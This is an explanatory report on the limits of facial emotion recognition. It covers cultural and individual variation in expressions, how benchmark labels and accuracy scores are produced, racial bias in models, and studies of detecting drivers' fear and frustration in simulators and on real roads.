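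In the largest study, 740,984 people in 12 countries watched advertisements. Viewers in individualist countries, where people emphasize self-expression more, furrowed their brows more. A car that used the same threshold for a scowl worldwide would probably register more scowls in those countries, even if drivers everywhere were equally angry.

Ekman explains such differences by display rules, which people learn as they grow up and which tell them when to show, hide or exaggerate an expression. On this account, the link between emotion and face is universal, but culture affects what others see. In a classic test, Friesen showed stressful films to Japanese and American students. The two groups made a similar range of faces, but when a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students covered their negative feelings with smiles and the Americans did not.

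Right after matches at the 2004 Olympics, winners from different parts of the world made similar faces, and so did losers. Within a few seconds, athletes from collectivist cultures, which put more weight on group harmony, tended to mask their reactions, while those from individualist cultures kept expressing them. A system that averages a face over several seconds would combine the initial reaction with any later masking.

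Russell's objection about display rules doesn't apply to these two studies, because they measured how expressions changed with the audience or over time. They also suggest that passengers affect a driver's expressions. A chauffeur in Tokyo may look calm or cheerful with a client in the back and different on the drive home, and a system that uses only images of the driver's face would classify the difference as a change in mood.

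Display rules could also make each scowl less informative. The driver in the earlier example scowled in 25% of angry minutes and 5% of the others, and a scowl meant anger 9% of the time. Suppose a driver elsewhere is angry just as often but has learned to hide it, and scowls in only 10% of angry minutes. The 5% may stay the same, because people don't learn to hide scowls caused by things like squinting at the sun. A scowl would then mean anger only 4% of the time, and the car would miss 90% of angry minutes.

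Faces can move in similar ways across cultures without reliably showing which emotion a person feels. Gallant and colleagues cite experiments by Linda Camras and her colleagues with 11-month-old American, Japanese and Chinese babies. An adult gently held the babies' arms to make them angry, or showed them a growling toy gorilla to frighten them. The babies' faces were largely similar across the three groups. But the researchers reported in 2003 that they found no clear relationship between the emotions and specific facial configurations, so a system could misread babies from all three countries in the same way.

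Posed faces vary more. All five studies in the review that asked adults or children to pose found cultural or regional differences. In one, people from five countries posed 22 emotions, and the researchers counted 104 local "accents", such as a lowered head for negative emotions in China. In another, Japanese adults who acted out a disgusting scenario did not wrinkle their noses, as the standard disgusted face requires. This is a problem for any supplier that trains its software on posed faces, which are easy to collect and label. *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* reports that the facial movements in such collections differ depending on which country produced the collection.

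Facial expressions can also vary within a country. In a French study, children from the Riviera produced expressions on request better than children from Paris. A supplier could not account for this variation just by shipping a different model to each country.

### Faces that don't follow the average

People's facial expressions differ within one country, and even within one family, in ways that no country-specific setting would capture. In *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues (2026) used an iPhone to track the facial movements of 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults. Each person posed anger, happiness and sadness 16 times in silence and 16 times while saying "my name is Jo and I'm a scientist".

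When posing happiness in silence, the autistic participants smiled less strongly and raised their cheeks less. When posing anger, they lowered their brows less and relied more on the mouth, so a detector that looks for anger mainly in the brows would tend to miss it in people who pose it this way. Their mouths also moved more jerkily when they posed anger in silence, so software that relies on the timing of a movement might need different training.

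The researchers separated the effects of autism from those of alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings that is common among autistic people. Participants with higher levels of alexithymia smiled more when they posed anger while speaking and turned their mouths down more when they posed happiness, so their angry and happy faces were harder to tell apart. Alexithymia also undermines the obvious remedy of using drivers' own reports of their emotions as labels, because drivers with alexithymia find it hardest to say what they feel.

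All of these expressions were posed, and 51 people is a small sample, so the study can't show how an autistic driver looks when a van cuts in. But it suggests that software trained on mostly non-autistic faces may learn rules that work less well for some customers than for others.

Some medical conditions reduce facial movement. Parkinson's disease often makes the face stiff and slow to move, a symptom that doctors call hypomimia or "masked face". People with Parkinson's can feel amused or upset while their faces hardly change, and others may wrongly think they are bored or depressed. Many still drive, at least in the early stages. Bell's palsy can temporarily paralyse one side of the face, and cosmetic injections between the eyebrows weaken the muscles that lower the brows, which is the main movement in a scowl. If a car gave any of these drivers a high "neutral" score, the score would reflect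 their reduced muscle movement rather than their mood.

Healthy people also vary a great deal in how much their faces move. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, for example, women smiled more strongly than men at the same joyful clips. Some people of either sex also have much livelier faces than others. A car can partly correct for this by comparing drivers with themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana's brow-lowering averages 1 on a scale of 0 to 10 and usually stays within 0.5 of that average, while Ben's averages 4 and usually stays within 1.5. With a fixed threshold of 5, the car would miss even Ana's fiercest scowl, which reaches 2.5, but would often respond to Ben's ordinary face. If the car instead subtracted each driver's average and divided by their usual variation, Ana's scowl would score 3, while a reading of 5 from Ben would score only 0.7.

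A personal baseline would also help with cultural differences in intensity, since it adjusts for a driver's still face whether the cause is upbringing or temperament. But building one takes some hours of ordinary driving, which a rental car won't have. A baseline also can't recover a movement that a driver with Parkinson's never makes, or reveal that a particular driver shows anger with the mouth. To identify that pattern, the system would need a source other than the face to establish when the driver was angry.

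## What do the accuracy figures of emotion-recognition software measure?

Developers train emotion-recognition software on pictures of faces labeled with emotions. In most large collections, strangers choose the labels by looking at the pictures. A reported accuracy of 90% usually means that the system gave the same answer as those strangers nine times out of ten, whether or not that answer matched what the people in the pictures felt.

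### From 40 votes to a score of 90%

RAF-DB is one of the collections that researchers use most. To build it, Li, Deng and Du searched the photo site Flickr for words such as "smile", "cry", "rage" and "terrified", and kept 29,672 pictures of faces (*Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild*, 2017). They gave 315 students and university staff an hour's tutorial on emotion and asked them to sort faces into seven categories, the usual six plus neutral. About 40 people judged each picture. An algorithm estimated how reliable each labeller was, and the researchers dropped 30 labellers' answers.

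Nobody asked the people in the pictures how they felt. Two of the same researchers later helped to add action units to some of the images. In their paper on that work, *RAF-AU Database*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that the emotional state of someone in an internet picture is unknown, and give this as a reason for relying on observers.

Developers usually test the seven categories on a subset of 15,339 faces, those for which only one category received more than one seventh of the votes, the average share. This leaves out about half the collection, including many faces on which the labellers disagreed. *Expression Analysis Based on Face Regions in Read-world Conditions* (2019) gives the standard split of 12,271 pictures for training and 3,068 for testing.

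During training, the network gives each category a share of the total for each picture, as in the earlier example where anger got 0.49 and neutral got 0.18. The training program then calculates a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the share given to the labelled category. If the label is anger, the penalty is 0.71 (−ln 0.49), and if the label is neutral, it is 1.71 (−ln 0.18). The program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this many times for all the training pictures. If a man in one picture was only squinting at the sun but most labellers said "anger", the network still gets a lower penalty the larger the share it gives to anger.

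For the test, the developer runs the network on the 3,068 pictures it has not seen and counts how often its top category matches the label. A score of 90% means about 2,761 matches. Nobody uses information about what a person felt at any point in the process.

Even as a measure of agreement, the score can hide failures on less common expressions. The test set contains 1,185 happy faces but only 162 angry and 74 fearful ones. A system that missed every angry and fearful face but got everything else right would score 92%. A carmaker that bought it to detect angry drivers could get no detections at all. Averaging the scores for the seven categories would expose the problem, because the same system would get only 71%.

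The votes can also be unreliable for mundane reasons. Yan and colleagues removed 305 pictures that showed several faces, after noticing that labellers had not always judged the same face. In one picture, some labellers had judged a smiling face and others a sad one. In another 253 pictures, expert coders couldn't confidently record any facial movement, although the labellers had seen an emotion.

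### When two labellers disagree

AffectNet is much larger than RAF-DB, but far fewer people labelled each face. Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) collected more than a million pictures by entering 1,250 emotion-related phrases into three search engines. Twelve trained annotators labelled 450,000 of them. Most of those pictures had only one annotator.

To check the labels, the researchers had two people independently annotate 36,000 pictures. The two annotators chose the same category for 60.7% of them. Agreement was highest for happy faces, at about 80%. When one annotator labeled a face angry, the other did too 62% of the time.

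The researchers set these pictures aside as a test set, so they had to settle the disagreements. If one annotator had chosen the emotion in the original search phrase, the researchers used that label, which settled about 12% of the whole set. For another 28%, they picked one of the two labels at random. The search phrases often didn't match the faces. Searches for angry people returned more faces that annotators called happy (29.5%) than angry (12.2%).

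AffectNet's annotators could answer "none" if a face looked, for example, tired, bored, confused or focused, and they did so for 35,322 pictures. Drivers are probably in one of these states much more often than they are disgusted. But a classifier with the dataset's eight standard categories (the usual six, contempt and neutral) has no output for any of these states.

In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) audited both collections using the best-performing model they found for each on a public leaderboard in 2022. The RAF-DB model scored 89% and the AffectNet model 66%. The RAF-DB model had seven categories instead of eight, and its test faces were ones for which 40 people's labels had produced a clear winner, so its higher score does not mean that it was much better at reading emotions.

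### Three tasks that share a name

"Emotion recognition" can refer to three different tasks, each with its own standard for a correct answer.

| Task | Source of the correct answer | Example of a correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a movement | Trained FACS coders | The brows went down |
| Predicting what observers will say | Labellers | Most people would call this face angry |
| Predicting what the person feels | The person's own report | This driver would say they were angry |

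RAF-DB and AffectNet scores measure performance on the second task, while a car designed to calm an angry driver needs to perform the third. Researchers in the field know the difference. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) defines facial expression recognition as recognising what a face displays, and uses another name for inferring a hidden state such as a felt emotion. But its introduction also lists detecting drivers' stress, which is a hidden state, among the uses of facial expression recognition.

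Some developers now state the distinction in their instructions to models. In one test of video-language models, *Chehre* (2026) tells the model to classify "the visible facial expression only". In another, it tells the model to act as an annotator with a particular persona, so the explicit goal is to predict observers' opinions.

Software that does well at one task may do less well at another. Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss (2019), in *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*, found that version 7 of FaceReader put 80% of standardised expressions in the expected emotion category, but agreed only moderately with human coders about which action units were present. Movement detection has the firmest standard of the three tasks, but even experts disagree about untidy pictures. The two coders of the RAF-AU images scored .64 on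 the overlap measure that Le Mau and colleagues used for actors' faces, where 1 means identical codes. Without a neutral picture of the same person, the coders often couldn't tell a lowered brow from a naturally low one.

### Scores fall when nobody is posing

Collections of posed faces instead take the correct answer from the instruction given to the volunteer. If a researcher asked a volunteer to look angry, the label is "anger", even if the volunteer was enjoying the session. Posed expressions tend to be intense and similar to one another, which makes them easy to classify.

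The best-known independent test of commercial products on both posed and spontaneous faces is now dated, but most of the products did worse on the spontaneous faces. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) reports how eight products classified 937 short videos. In 467 of them, people posed the six emotions on request. In the other 470, students reacted to scenes from films and television. Across all the videos, the products were correct between 48% and 62% of the time, with Affectiva's at 50%, while 14 human observers averaged 72%.

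Microsoft's software scored 53%. Barrett and colleagues quote an earlier description of the service in which Microsoft called emotions "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Microsoft withdrew emotion inference from its face service in 2022.

The test didn't measure how accurately the products identified what people felt in either type of video. The people who had made the database labelled the spontaneous videos using their own judgement, and they labelled only three of the 470 videos "anger". A carmaker could therefore learn almost nothing from the test about how well the products detected spontaneous anger.

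Dupré and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yitzhak and colleagues in which an earlier program, CERT, correctly classified 89% of intense, stereotyped expressions but only 21% of subtle ones. Human observers' accuracy dropped only from 88% to 79%, so the subtle faces still contained plenty of information that the program could not use.

More recently, Kim, Bian and Krumhuber (2025), in *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases*, reported typical scores on spontaneous faces of 50% to 70% for software and 15% to 65% for human observers. These ranges come from different experiments with different faces, so they do not show that software outperforms people. They also rest partly on the 2020 test, which Krumhuber worked on too. According to the review, anger is scarce in the data because some databases leave out anger and fear, probably because both are hard to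 provoke in a laboratory. Some researchers go further to provoke emotions: for BP4D-Spontaneous, they told volunteers jokes, insulted them, startled them and gave them something unpleasant to smell, and also collected their self-reports.

Training on posed faces does not prepare software well for other faces. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on posed laboratory faces and tested it on RAF-DB, where it matched 39% of the labels. When they trained it on RAF-DB and tested it on the laboratory faces, it matched 62%. A modern network would do better on both tests, but the comparison suggests that RAF-DB's internet pictures contained a wider variety of faces.

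Many of the internet pictures are posed too. Khan and Stinson judged 46.5% of 381 AffectNet pictures and 35.3% of 380 RAF-DB pictures to be posed. They looked for signs such as a recognisable actor, a plain studio background, or a person staring into the camera under professional lighting. They also counted a smile without raised cheeks as posed, which is a doubtful rule, since people can raise their cheeks on purpose and happy people often smile without raising them. And they sampled each emotion equally, although happy faces dominate both collections, so the percentages don't describe the collections as a whole. Still, many of the faces in these supposedly natural collections probably belong to people performing for a photographer, which few drivers do on the way to work.

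### Smiling faces labelled angry

Khan and Stinson also tested whether the two models gave different results for people of different races. They ran them on FairFace, a large collection of photographs with roughly equal numbers of people from seven racial groups. Observers had assigned people to these groups by appearance. For 2,650 of the models' predictions, Khan and Stinson then checked whether the person was smiling or had a neutral face.

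The table shows the faces that the models had labelled with a negative emotion (anger, sadness, disgust or contempt).

| Observed race | Actually smiling | Actually neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 72.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 83.4% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 84.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 89.1% |

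The models were poor for everyone, since more than half of the white people they labelled negative were smiling or neutral. They were clearly worse for the other groups, though the difference in smiling between Latino and white people could be due to chance. When the models labelled a Black person negative, the person's face usually showed no visible sign of a negative emotion. These percentages are shares of the negative labels, so the 33% doesn't mean that the models labelled a third of smiling Black people angry or sad.

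This fault differs from misreading a feeling, because anyone can see that the person is smiling. It could come from the pictures, since 77% of the people in RAF-DB are white and 8% are Black, and only 4% of the pictures that Khan and Stinson sampled showed people with the darkest skin. It could also come from the labellers. Khan and Stinson cite research in which people judged the faces of other racial groups more negatively, but they had too few pictures of dark-skinned people to test whether the same bias had affected these labels. If it had, an ordinary accuracy score would not reveal it, because the test labels would contain the same bias as the training labels and a model would score higher by copying it.

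The audit covers two research models from 2021 and 2022, so the products in today's cars may perform better or worse. A carmaker would need to run this kind of test on its own software, particularly on neutral faces, because drivers' faces are neutral most of the time.

### What the speaker felt

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) examined how well observer labels prepare software for the third task. They trained a model on observers' opinions and tested it on people's own reports. They used speech recordings and transcripts, with no images of faces, so their results are evidence about observer labels but not about camera-based software.

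Researchers trained models on podcast clips that listeners had rated for valence and arousal. They then tested the models on MuSE, a set of 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each. The speakers had rated their own feelings after the monologues.

The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is stricter than an ordinary correlation. It is 1 if the predictions equal the true ratings and about 0 if they are unrelated. For predictions *x* and true ratings *y*, with correlation *ρ*, means *μ* and standard deviations *σ*, the formula is:

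concordance = 2*ρσ*ₓ*σ*ᵧ ÷ (*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ² + (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)²)

The last term lowers the score when predictions are consistently too high or too low. Suppose a driver's arousal is rated 1, 2 and 3 on three journeys, and the software predicts 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1 because the predictions rise in step with the ratings, but the concordance is .25 because each prediction is two points too high. A car that acts whenever predicted arousal reaches 3 would act on all three journeys instead of only the last, so concordance is the more useful measure here.

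On the monologues, the best audio model scored .48 when predicting how aroused observers thought the speakers were, but .03 when predicting how aroused the speakers said they were. Valence predictions were better, with most models scoring between about .26 and .34.

The errors may come from the labels rather than the models. The concordance between the observers' ratings, which served as the labels, and the speakers' own reports was −.18 for arousal and .35 for valence. A model that reproduced the observers' ratings perfectly would therefore still have failed to identify how aroused the speakers felt.

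The same models scored higher on IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations, with up to .53 for self-reported arousal and .42 for self-reported valence. But the actors, like Fritsch's tennis players, had rated their feelings while watching recordings of themselves, which probably made the two kinds of label more similar.

Accuracy varied greatly with how much a recording's content mattered personally to the speaker, which the researchers had a language model score from 1 to 5. Concordance for valence rose to between .6 and .8 in the most significant recordings, but was close to zero in those that scored 1 or 2. People who talk about something important to them presumably say more about how they feel, so the predictions can draw largely on their words. The result needs some caution, because the language model that scored the recordings also made the most successful predictions, and the researchers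 hand-checked only a tenth of its scores. It is encouraging for a voice assistant whose driver is describing a row with their sister, but a request for directions to the nearest petrol station contains much less information about how the driver feels.

### Current models match the experts' eyes

Dupré's human observers outperformed all eight products in 2020, but people now have no clear advantage over vision-language models at judging which emotion a face appears to show. These general-purpose AI models take in pictures as well as text and have not needed special training on emotions.

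In *EMONET-FACE*, an early test of vision-language models, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) had four psychology experts rate 2,500 portraits for 40 emotions, each on a scale from 0 to 7. Many of the models did no better than random guessing. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, traced much of this failure to the prompts. One prompt required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected only three had to list 22 more. Changing the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the experts from chance level (−.001) to .432.

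These figures are weighted kappas, which measure agreement on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A two-point gap between ratings counts four times as heavily as a one-point gap. Hallmen and colleagues asked eleven freely downloadable models a yes-or-no question about each emotion, such as whether the face expressed anger, and used the probability that the model assigned to "yes". On the five emotions that the experts agreed about most, the models averaged .553, compared with .468 between two experts. All eleven models agreed with an individual expert better than a second expert did. Of the five emotions, only anger had a model average (.458) slightly below the experts' agreement. Against the combined judgement of three experts, a harder standard, only one model was clearly ahead.

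The models in this test had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the strongest commercial models may score even higher. But an image generator produced all 2,500 portraits, from prompts that asked for a person who seemed to feel an emotion such as triumph. The people pictured don't exist and felt nothing, so a model could score a perfect 1 on this benchmark without ever being right about a feeling. Hallmen and colleagues state that the ratings record what observers perceive.

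Emotions are still hard to recognize in less tidy recordings. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven recent multimodal models on recordings in which some of the signals were missing or degraded. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, had an F1 score of 46.6 out of 100. An F1 score is high only if a model finds most cases of an emotion and most of its detections are correct. Most of the seven models were smaller, cheaper versions, so this is not the limit of what current AI can do. When facial details were blurred, removing the audio lowered Gemini's score from 49.8 to 37.3. Sound may similarly help with a driver in sunglasses at dusk, if the driver is talking.

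Another recent test, *E³mo-Bench* (2026), scores expressed and evoked emotion separately. One small open model, InteractiveOmni-8B, scored about .50 overall on expressed emotion but about .40 on evoked emotion. This is another sign that a single figure for "emotion understanding" can combine quite different abilities.

### Better labels, not just better models

A better model agrees more often with its labels, but this helps it recognize feelings only to the extent that the labels match those feelings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that observers' labels match what drivers feel in 60 cases out of 100. Software that agrees with the labels in 90 cases could match the feelings in anywhere from 50 cases, if all ten disagreements replace correct labels with wrong ones, to 70, if all ten correct wrong labels. A model that agrees with the labels in all 100 cases would have a perfect benchmark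 score but would still be wrong about what the driver feels in 40 of them.

Adding labellers reduces individual errors but not shared ones. If one of forty labellers is careless, the others can outvote them, but if most people mistake a squint for anger, most of the forty will too, and a better network will reproduce that mistake more consistently.

Training on self-reports would at least give the software the right target. Yan and colleagues think that self-report, despite its flaws, may be the most reliable way to label an emotion, but they note that it is hard to collect. Adding some self-reports to the training data is also not enough. When El-Tawil and colleagues trained their audio model further on the actors' self-reports, its concordance with the valence that MuSE speakers reported fell from .26 to .04. They suspect that what the model learned from acted speech did not carry over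 to natural speech. In-car software would probably need self-reports from people who were actually driving.

Context could help software tell apart faces that look the same. If the software has data showing that the sun is low and straight ahead, it could discount a squint as a sign of emotion. It could not learn to do this from labelled images of cropped faces, however many there were.

Personal history may add even more, because most of what faces revealed about feelings in Cowen's webcam experiment was particular to the individual. A model trained on averages can't learn that part. In-car software could learn it if drivers were occasionally asked how they feel, but anger is rare. If a driver is angry in 2% of minutes, it would take about 2,500 questions at random moments to collect 50 reports of anger. Asking only when the software detects anger would be quicker, but it would show only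 which detections were right or wrong, and would miss the times when the driver was furious and their face didn't show it.

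## How well does facial emotion recognition work on drivers?

People in cars keep a neutral face most of the time, even when they report a strong feeling. In a simulator experiment published in 2025, riders felt uncomfortable when an automated car braked hard for a pedestrian, but fear was not the main expression on any rider's face. Researchers have had more success recognising frustration, at least under favourable conditions. The highest accuracy figures come from datasets that make the task much easier than it would be on a commute, often for good practical reasons.

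### Braking for a pedestrian

*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis et al., 2025), a study from Delft University of Technology and Siemens, tested whether a camera can detect when the occupants of a self-driving car feel unsafe. Thirty-two people rode alone in a moving simulator that reproduced a real drive on an airfield. The simulated car went down a straight road, took a wide right-hand bend and halted at a stop sign, where a pedestrian crossed in half of the rides. The car drove calmly in some rides and in others used a "dynamic" style that left less time to avoid a collision.

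Each person experienced all four combinations twice. Throughout each ride, they turned a knob to rate their comfort from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable). Comfort fell as the car cornered and braked, then recovered. The pedestrian made no significant difference when the car drove calmly but doubled the drop in comfort when it drove dynamically, even though the car approached the sign in exactly the same way with or without the pedestrian. The riders were presumably thinking about what would happen if the car failed to stop.

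The researchers analysed faces only in the most uncomfortable combination, the dynamic ride with the pedestrian. They used DDAMFN++, a neural network that scores well on RAF-DB, a set of face images from the internet. They analysed 24 of the 32 riders and excluded the others because their comfort ratings were inconsistent or the software couldn't read their faces reliably. Glasses, a downward gaze and skin tone caused problems for the software, and a carmaker could not exclude customers for any of these.

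Fifteen of the 24 faces stayed neutral in both rides. Of the other nine, eight showed a "happy" expression, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, and four showed surprise, with some showing both. Over all the frames, neutral received 92.0% of the network's total score, happy 3.1% and sad 2.3%. Fear received 0.2%, the lowest share of the seven categories.

The researchers compared the videos with the ratings and found that the network had not missed any visible reaction. The riders' faces hardly moved, so a better network would have made little difference, even though this one is known to mistake fear for sadness or surprise. The researchers had also tried a second network with excellent published scores, but it labelled every rider neutral, and did the same with webcam footage of very exaggerated expressions.

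Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the smiles may have shown relief. A car that classified them as enjoyment and adapted its driving to please its passengers might drive aggressively towards a pedestrian again.

The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of facial expressions. The riders knew that nobody could get hurt, and many said they had enjoyed themselves, which may explain the lack of visible fear and some of the smiles. The screen was the only light in the room, the webcam was often above eye level, and the eye-tracking glasses hid part of some faces. Riders also saw the same scene more than once, unlike in a real near miss. Only one of those who reacted did so as strongly the second time, although the comfort ratings stayed fairly consistent. Nobody was steering, and a driver who has to brake in time may react differently from a passenger. The sample was also small. Even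 if 12% of all riders would visibly show fear, a group of 24 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

Software also detected little emotion in earlier experiments. In a 2016 study cited by Van Elburg and colleagues, Wintersberger, Riener and Frison filmed passengers in a moving simulator during critical situations. Software classified 94.3% of about 31,000 images as neutral, 4.4% as happy and none as fearful. The few expressions it detected still carried some information, because they differed significantly depending on whether a man, a woman or an automated system was driving. Heart-rate variability did not. In another study, eight people watched videos of automated city driving, and the software again never detected fear.

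### What the riders' skin showed

The riders' bodies did react to the ride. The researchers used electrodes on two fingertips to measure skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become active. A program could tell calm rides from dynamic ones 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, using the timing and height of the largest skin conductance peak in each ride. The researchers discarded the data of six people whose readings had fallen implausibly low, perhaps because the straps were loose.

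They also trained a network to predict the comfort rating from the preceding five seconds of data. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within one point of a middling rating or two points of an extreme one.

| Data the network used | Average error on the 0–10 scale | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The car's acceleration | 1.33 | 62.9% |
| Skin conductance | 1.66 | 55.5% |
| Both | 1.35 | 65.1% |

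Skin conductance contained information about discomfort. When the researchers tested the network on riders it had not trained on, its predictions from skin conductance alone rose and fell with the ratings for all 14 of them, significantly for 11. Acceleration alone predicted the ratings better, and a car already measures how hard it is braking. But the comparison favours acceleration because every rider went through the same few manoeuvres. The network could learn the usual rating at each moment of the ride, which it could not do on an unfamiliar road.

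### Frustration shows around the mouth

A traffic jam lasts much longer than a near miss, so a camera has more time to detect a driver's frustration. In *Recognizing Frustration of Drivers From Face Video Recordings and Brain Activation Measurements* (2018), Ihme, Unni and colleagues filmed 30 people playing parcel couriers in a driving simulator. The participants had six minutes for each delivery and were promised €2 for each one they made on time. In three of the six drives, red lights, roadworks, slow cars and a dawdling pedestrian repeatedly delayed them. On average, they rated their frustration at 6.3 for these drives and 4.4 for the smooth ones.

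Commercial software measured 18 action units. For each participant, a statistical model then classified every second of video as part of a frustrating drive or a smooth one. It was right 62% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 70% or higher for ten participants but below 50% for three, so the method seems to work much better on some faces than others.

Each model was tailored to one driver, as it could be in a privately owned car, so 62% is a modest result. But the labels were crude, because every second of a frustrating drive counted as frustrated, including any stretch of open road between two red lights. Some of the apparent mistakes may have been moments when the driver was in fact calm.

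The researchers also sorted the faces into five common patterns and compared how often each one appeared.

| Facial pattern | Frustrating drives | Smooth drives |
|---|---|---|
| Raised chin, puckered and pressed lips, wrinkled nose | 27.3% | 10.9% |
| Lowered brows, wrinkled nose, lips sucked in | 19.2% | 22.8% |
| Smile with raised cheeks | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Slight smile | 20.6% | 22.6% |
| No clear movement | 22.7% | 33.7% |

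The pattern centred on the mouth is a real success for facial measurement. It was two and a half times as common in the frustrating drives, and people who reported more frustration showed it more. Earlier researchers had also linked frustration to movements around the mouth. (The wrinkled nose is less certain, because the software may have mistaken eyebrow movements for it.)

Frowns and smiles, by contrast, were no more common when these drivers were frustrated, so a car could not have detected their frustration by checking for lowered brows.

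Even the mouth pattern would be wrong more often than right in ordinary use. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver is frustrated 10% of the time. If the rates in the table held on the road, the pattern would indicate frustration about 22% of the time. It may still be accurate enough for suggesting another route, since the driver can ignore the suggestion.

In a second experiment, Ihme and colleagues measured blood flow in the brains of 12 other drivers and reached an accuracy of 78%. The drivers had to wear a cap of light sensors, so this method is unlikely to replace the cabin camera soon.

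### Shouting at the satnav on real roads

*Driver Frustration Detection from Audio and Video in the Wild* (Abdić, Fridman and colleagues, 2016) reported a higher figure from real traffic. The researchers used recordings of people driving a Chevrolet or a Volvo while entering and cancelling destinations by voice. Afterwards, the drivers rated their frustration with the system from 1 to 10. The researchers called drivers who gave a rating of 7 to 9 "frustrated" and those who gave 1 to 3 "satisfied", and left out everyone in between.

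The researchers selected 20 of the 80 drivers. Many videos were too badly lit for the software to measure the face, so they rejected any driver whose face it had found in fewer than 80% of the frames. They also wanted equal numbers of frustrated and satisfied drivers, although far more people had reported low frustration than high.

Affectiva's software measured 14 facial actions, and the researchers added the position and angle of the head. Their program distinguished frustrated drivers from satisfied ones with 81.2% accuracy from a single video clip and 77.4% from a single clip of the driver's voice. When the program took a majority vote over nine successive clips, or about a minute of interaction, accuracy rose to 88.5%, but it fell to 82.8% after about two minutes.

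This is some of the best evidence in favour of facial emotion recognition in cars. The drivers were on real roads, they supplied the labels, and the researchers always tested the program on people it had not trained on. The 81.2% is probably still too high. Each driver's clips all had the same label, so the 615 clips amount to 20 people sorted into two groups. The researchers also tried 36 versions of the program and reported the one with the best average result, which favours versions that happened to suit these 20 people.

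It is also unclear how much the program relied on expressions. Three of the five most informative kinds of measurement were the horizontal positions of the eyes and mouth in the picture, and a fourth was head tilt. Frustrated drivers may have shifted in their seats or leaned towards the screen, which would be a useful sign of frustration. But the program may also have partly learned where particular people sat.

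The fifth measurement was smiling, which was common among the frustrated drivers, as it was among the students filling in Hoque's web form. An accompanying web page, *Detecting Driver Frustration from Audio and Video in the Wild*, shows two of the drivers side by side. The one who looks more frustrated had given a rating of 1, and the other had given a 9. A smile could help this program because every clip showed someone dealing with a voice system. A smile at a passenger's joke would mean something else, and nobody tested the program on smiles of that kind.

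### Drivers who label their own feelings

In *On-Road Driver Emotion Recognition Using Facial Expression* (2022), Xiao, Li and colleagues at Chongqing University in China trained software on drivers' own reports of what they felt. Twenty-five people aged 21 to 31 each drove around the city for about 90 minutes, at various times from morning to night. Each driver later watched three-second clips showing their own face alongside footage of the road ahead, and labelled each clip as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral.

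The researchers' preferred network matched the drivers' labels on 96.6% of the test images. Its accuracy on a new driver would probably be far lower. The researchers don't describe keeping any driver out of the training data, so the network was probably trained on images of every driver in the test. They also made copies of the images of rarer emotions, rotating them or changing their brightness or contrast, before dividing the collection into training and test images, so a test image could be a slightly tilted copy of a training image. Judging by the procedure they describe, nearly half of the 464 images labelled "fear" were altered copies.

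Emotions were rare on these drives. The researchers kept one in ten of the neutral images, which left 6,265, so about 62,650 of the original 69,923 images, or about 90%, were neutral. Software that labeled every image "neutral" would have matched about 90% of the original labels.

The drivers' labels also depended partly on the traffic. Xiao and colleagues deliberately showed them the road because some expressions were too subtle for the drivers to judge from their faces alone. A driver who saw a pedestrian step out might click "surprise" whatever their face had done. This may well make the labels more accurate, but the face images given to the network lacked some of the information the drivers used to choose them.

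Another Chongqing-led team used a simulator instead of real roads to collect more examples of emotion. For *A multimodal psychological, physiological and behavioural dataset for human emotions* (2022), Li, Tan and colleagues first asked 409 people which situations provoke which emotions. Oncoming drivers who leave their high beams on would anger 84% of them, and a mountain road beside a cliff would frighten 76%. The researchers then showed 40 people in the simulator a short video of the situation chosen most often for each emotion, filmed from the driver's viewpoint. After each video, participants drove along a straight road while trying to sustain the emotion, then rated what they had felt.

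The resulting dataset, PPB-Emo, contains 30 seconds from each of 240 drives. It includes video of the driver's face from several angles, brain activity and use of the controls. The team discarded another 40 drives because the participant had not felt the intended emotion. The team induced anger in 34 of the 40 participants but disgust in only 25.

A driver's rating of their own feelings right after a drive of about two minutes is much better evidence than a stranger's opinion of a photograph. But anger accounts for 14% of the recordings in PPB-Emo, a far larger share than most drivers would experience in a week. Ten seconds of another car's headlights is also a mild provocation, and asking people to keep an emotion going may make them act a little.

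An earlier dataset, *A Spontaneous Driver Emotion Facial Expression (DEFE) Dataset for Intelligent Vehicles* (2020), also uses self-reports. It includes both named emotions, such as anger and happiness, and ratings on more general scales. The paper notes that people often need training before they can use such scales, so they would be inconvenient in a car that asked its owner how they felt.

### Acting angry in a parked car

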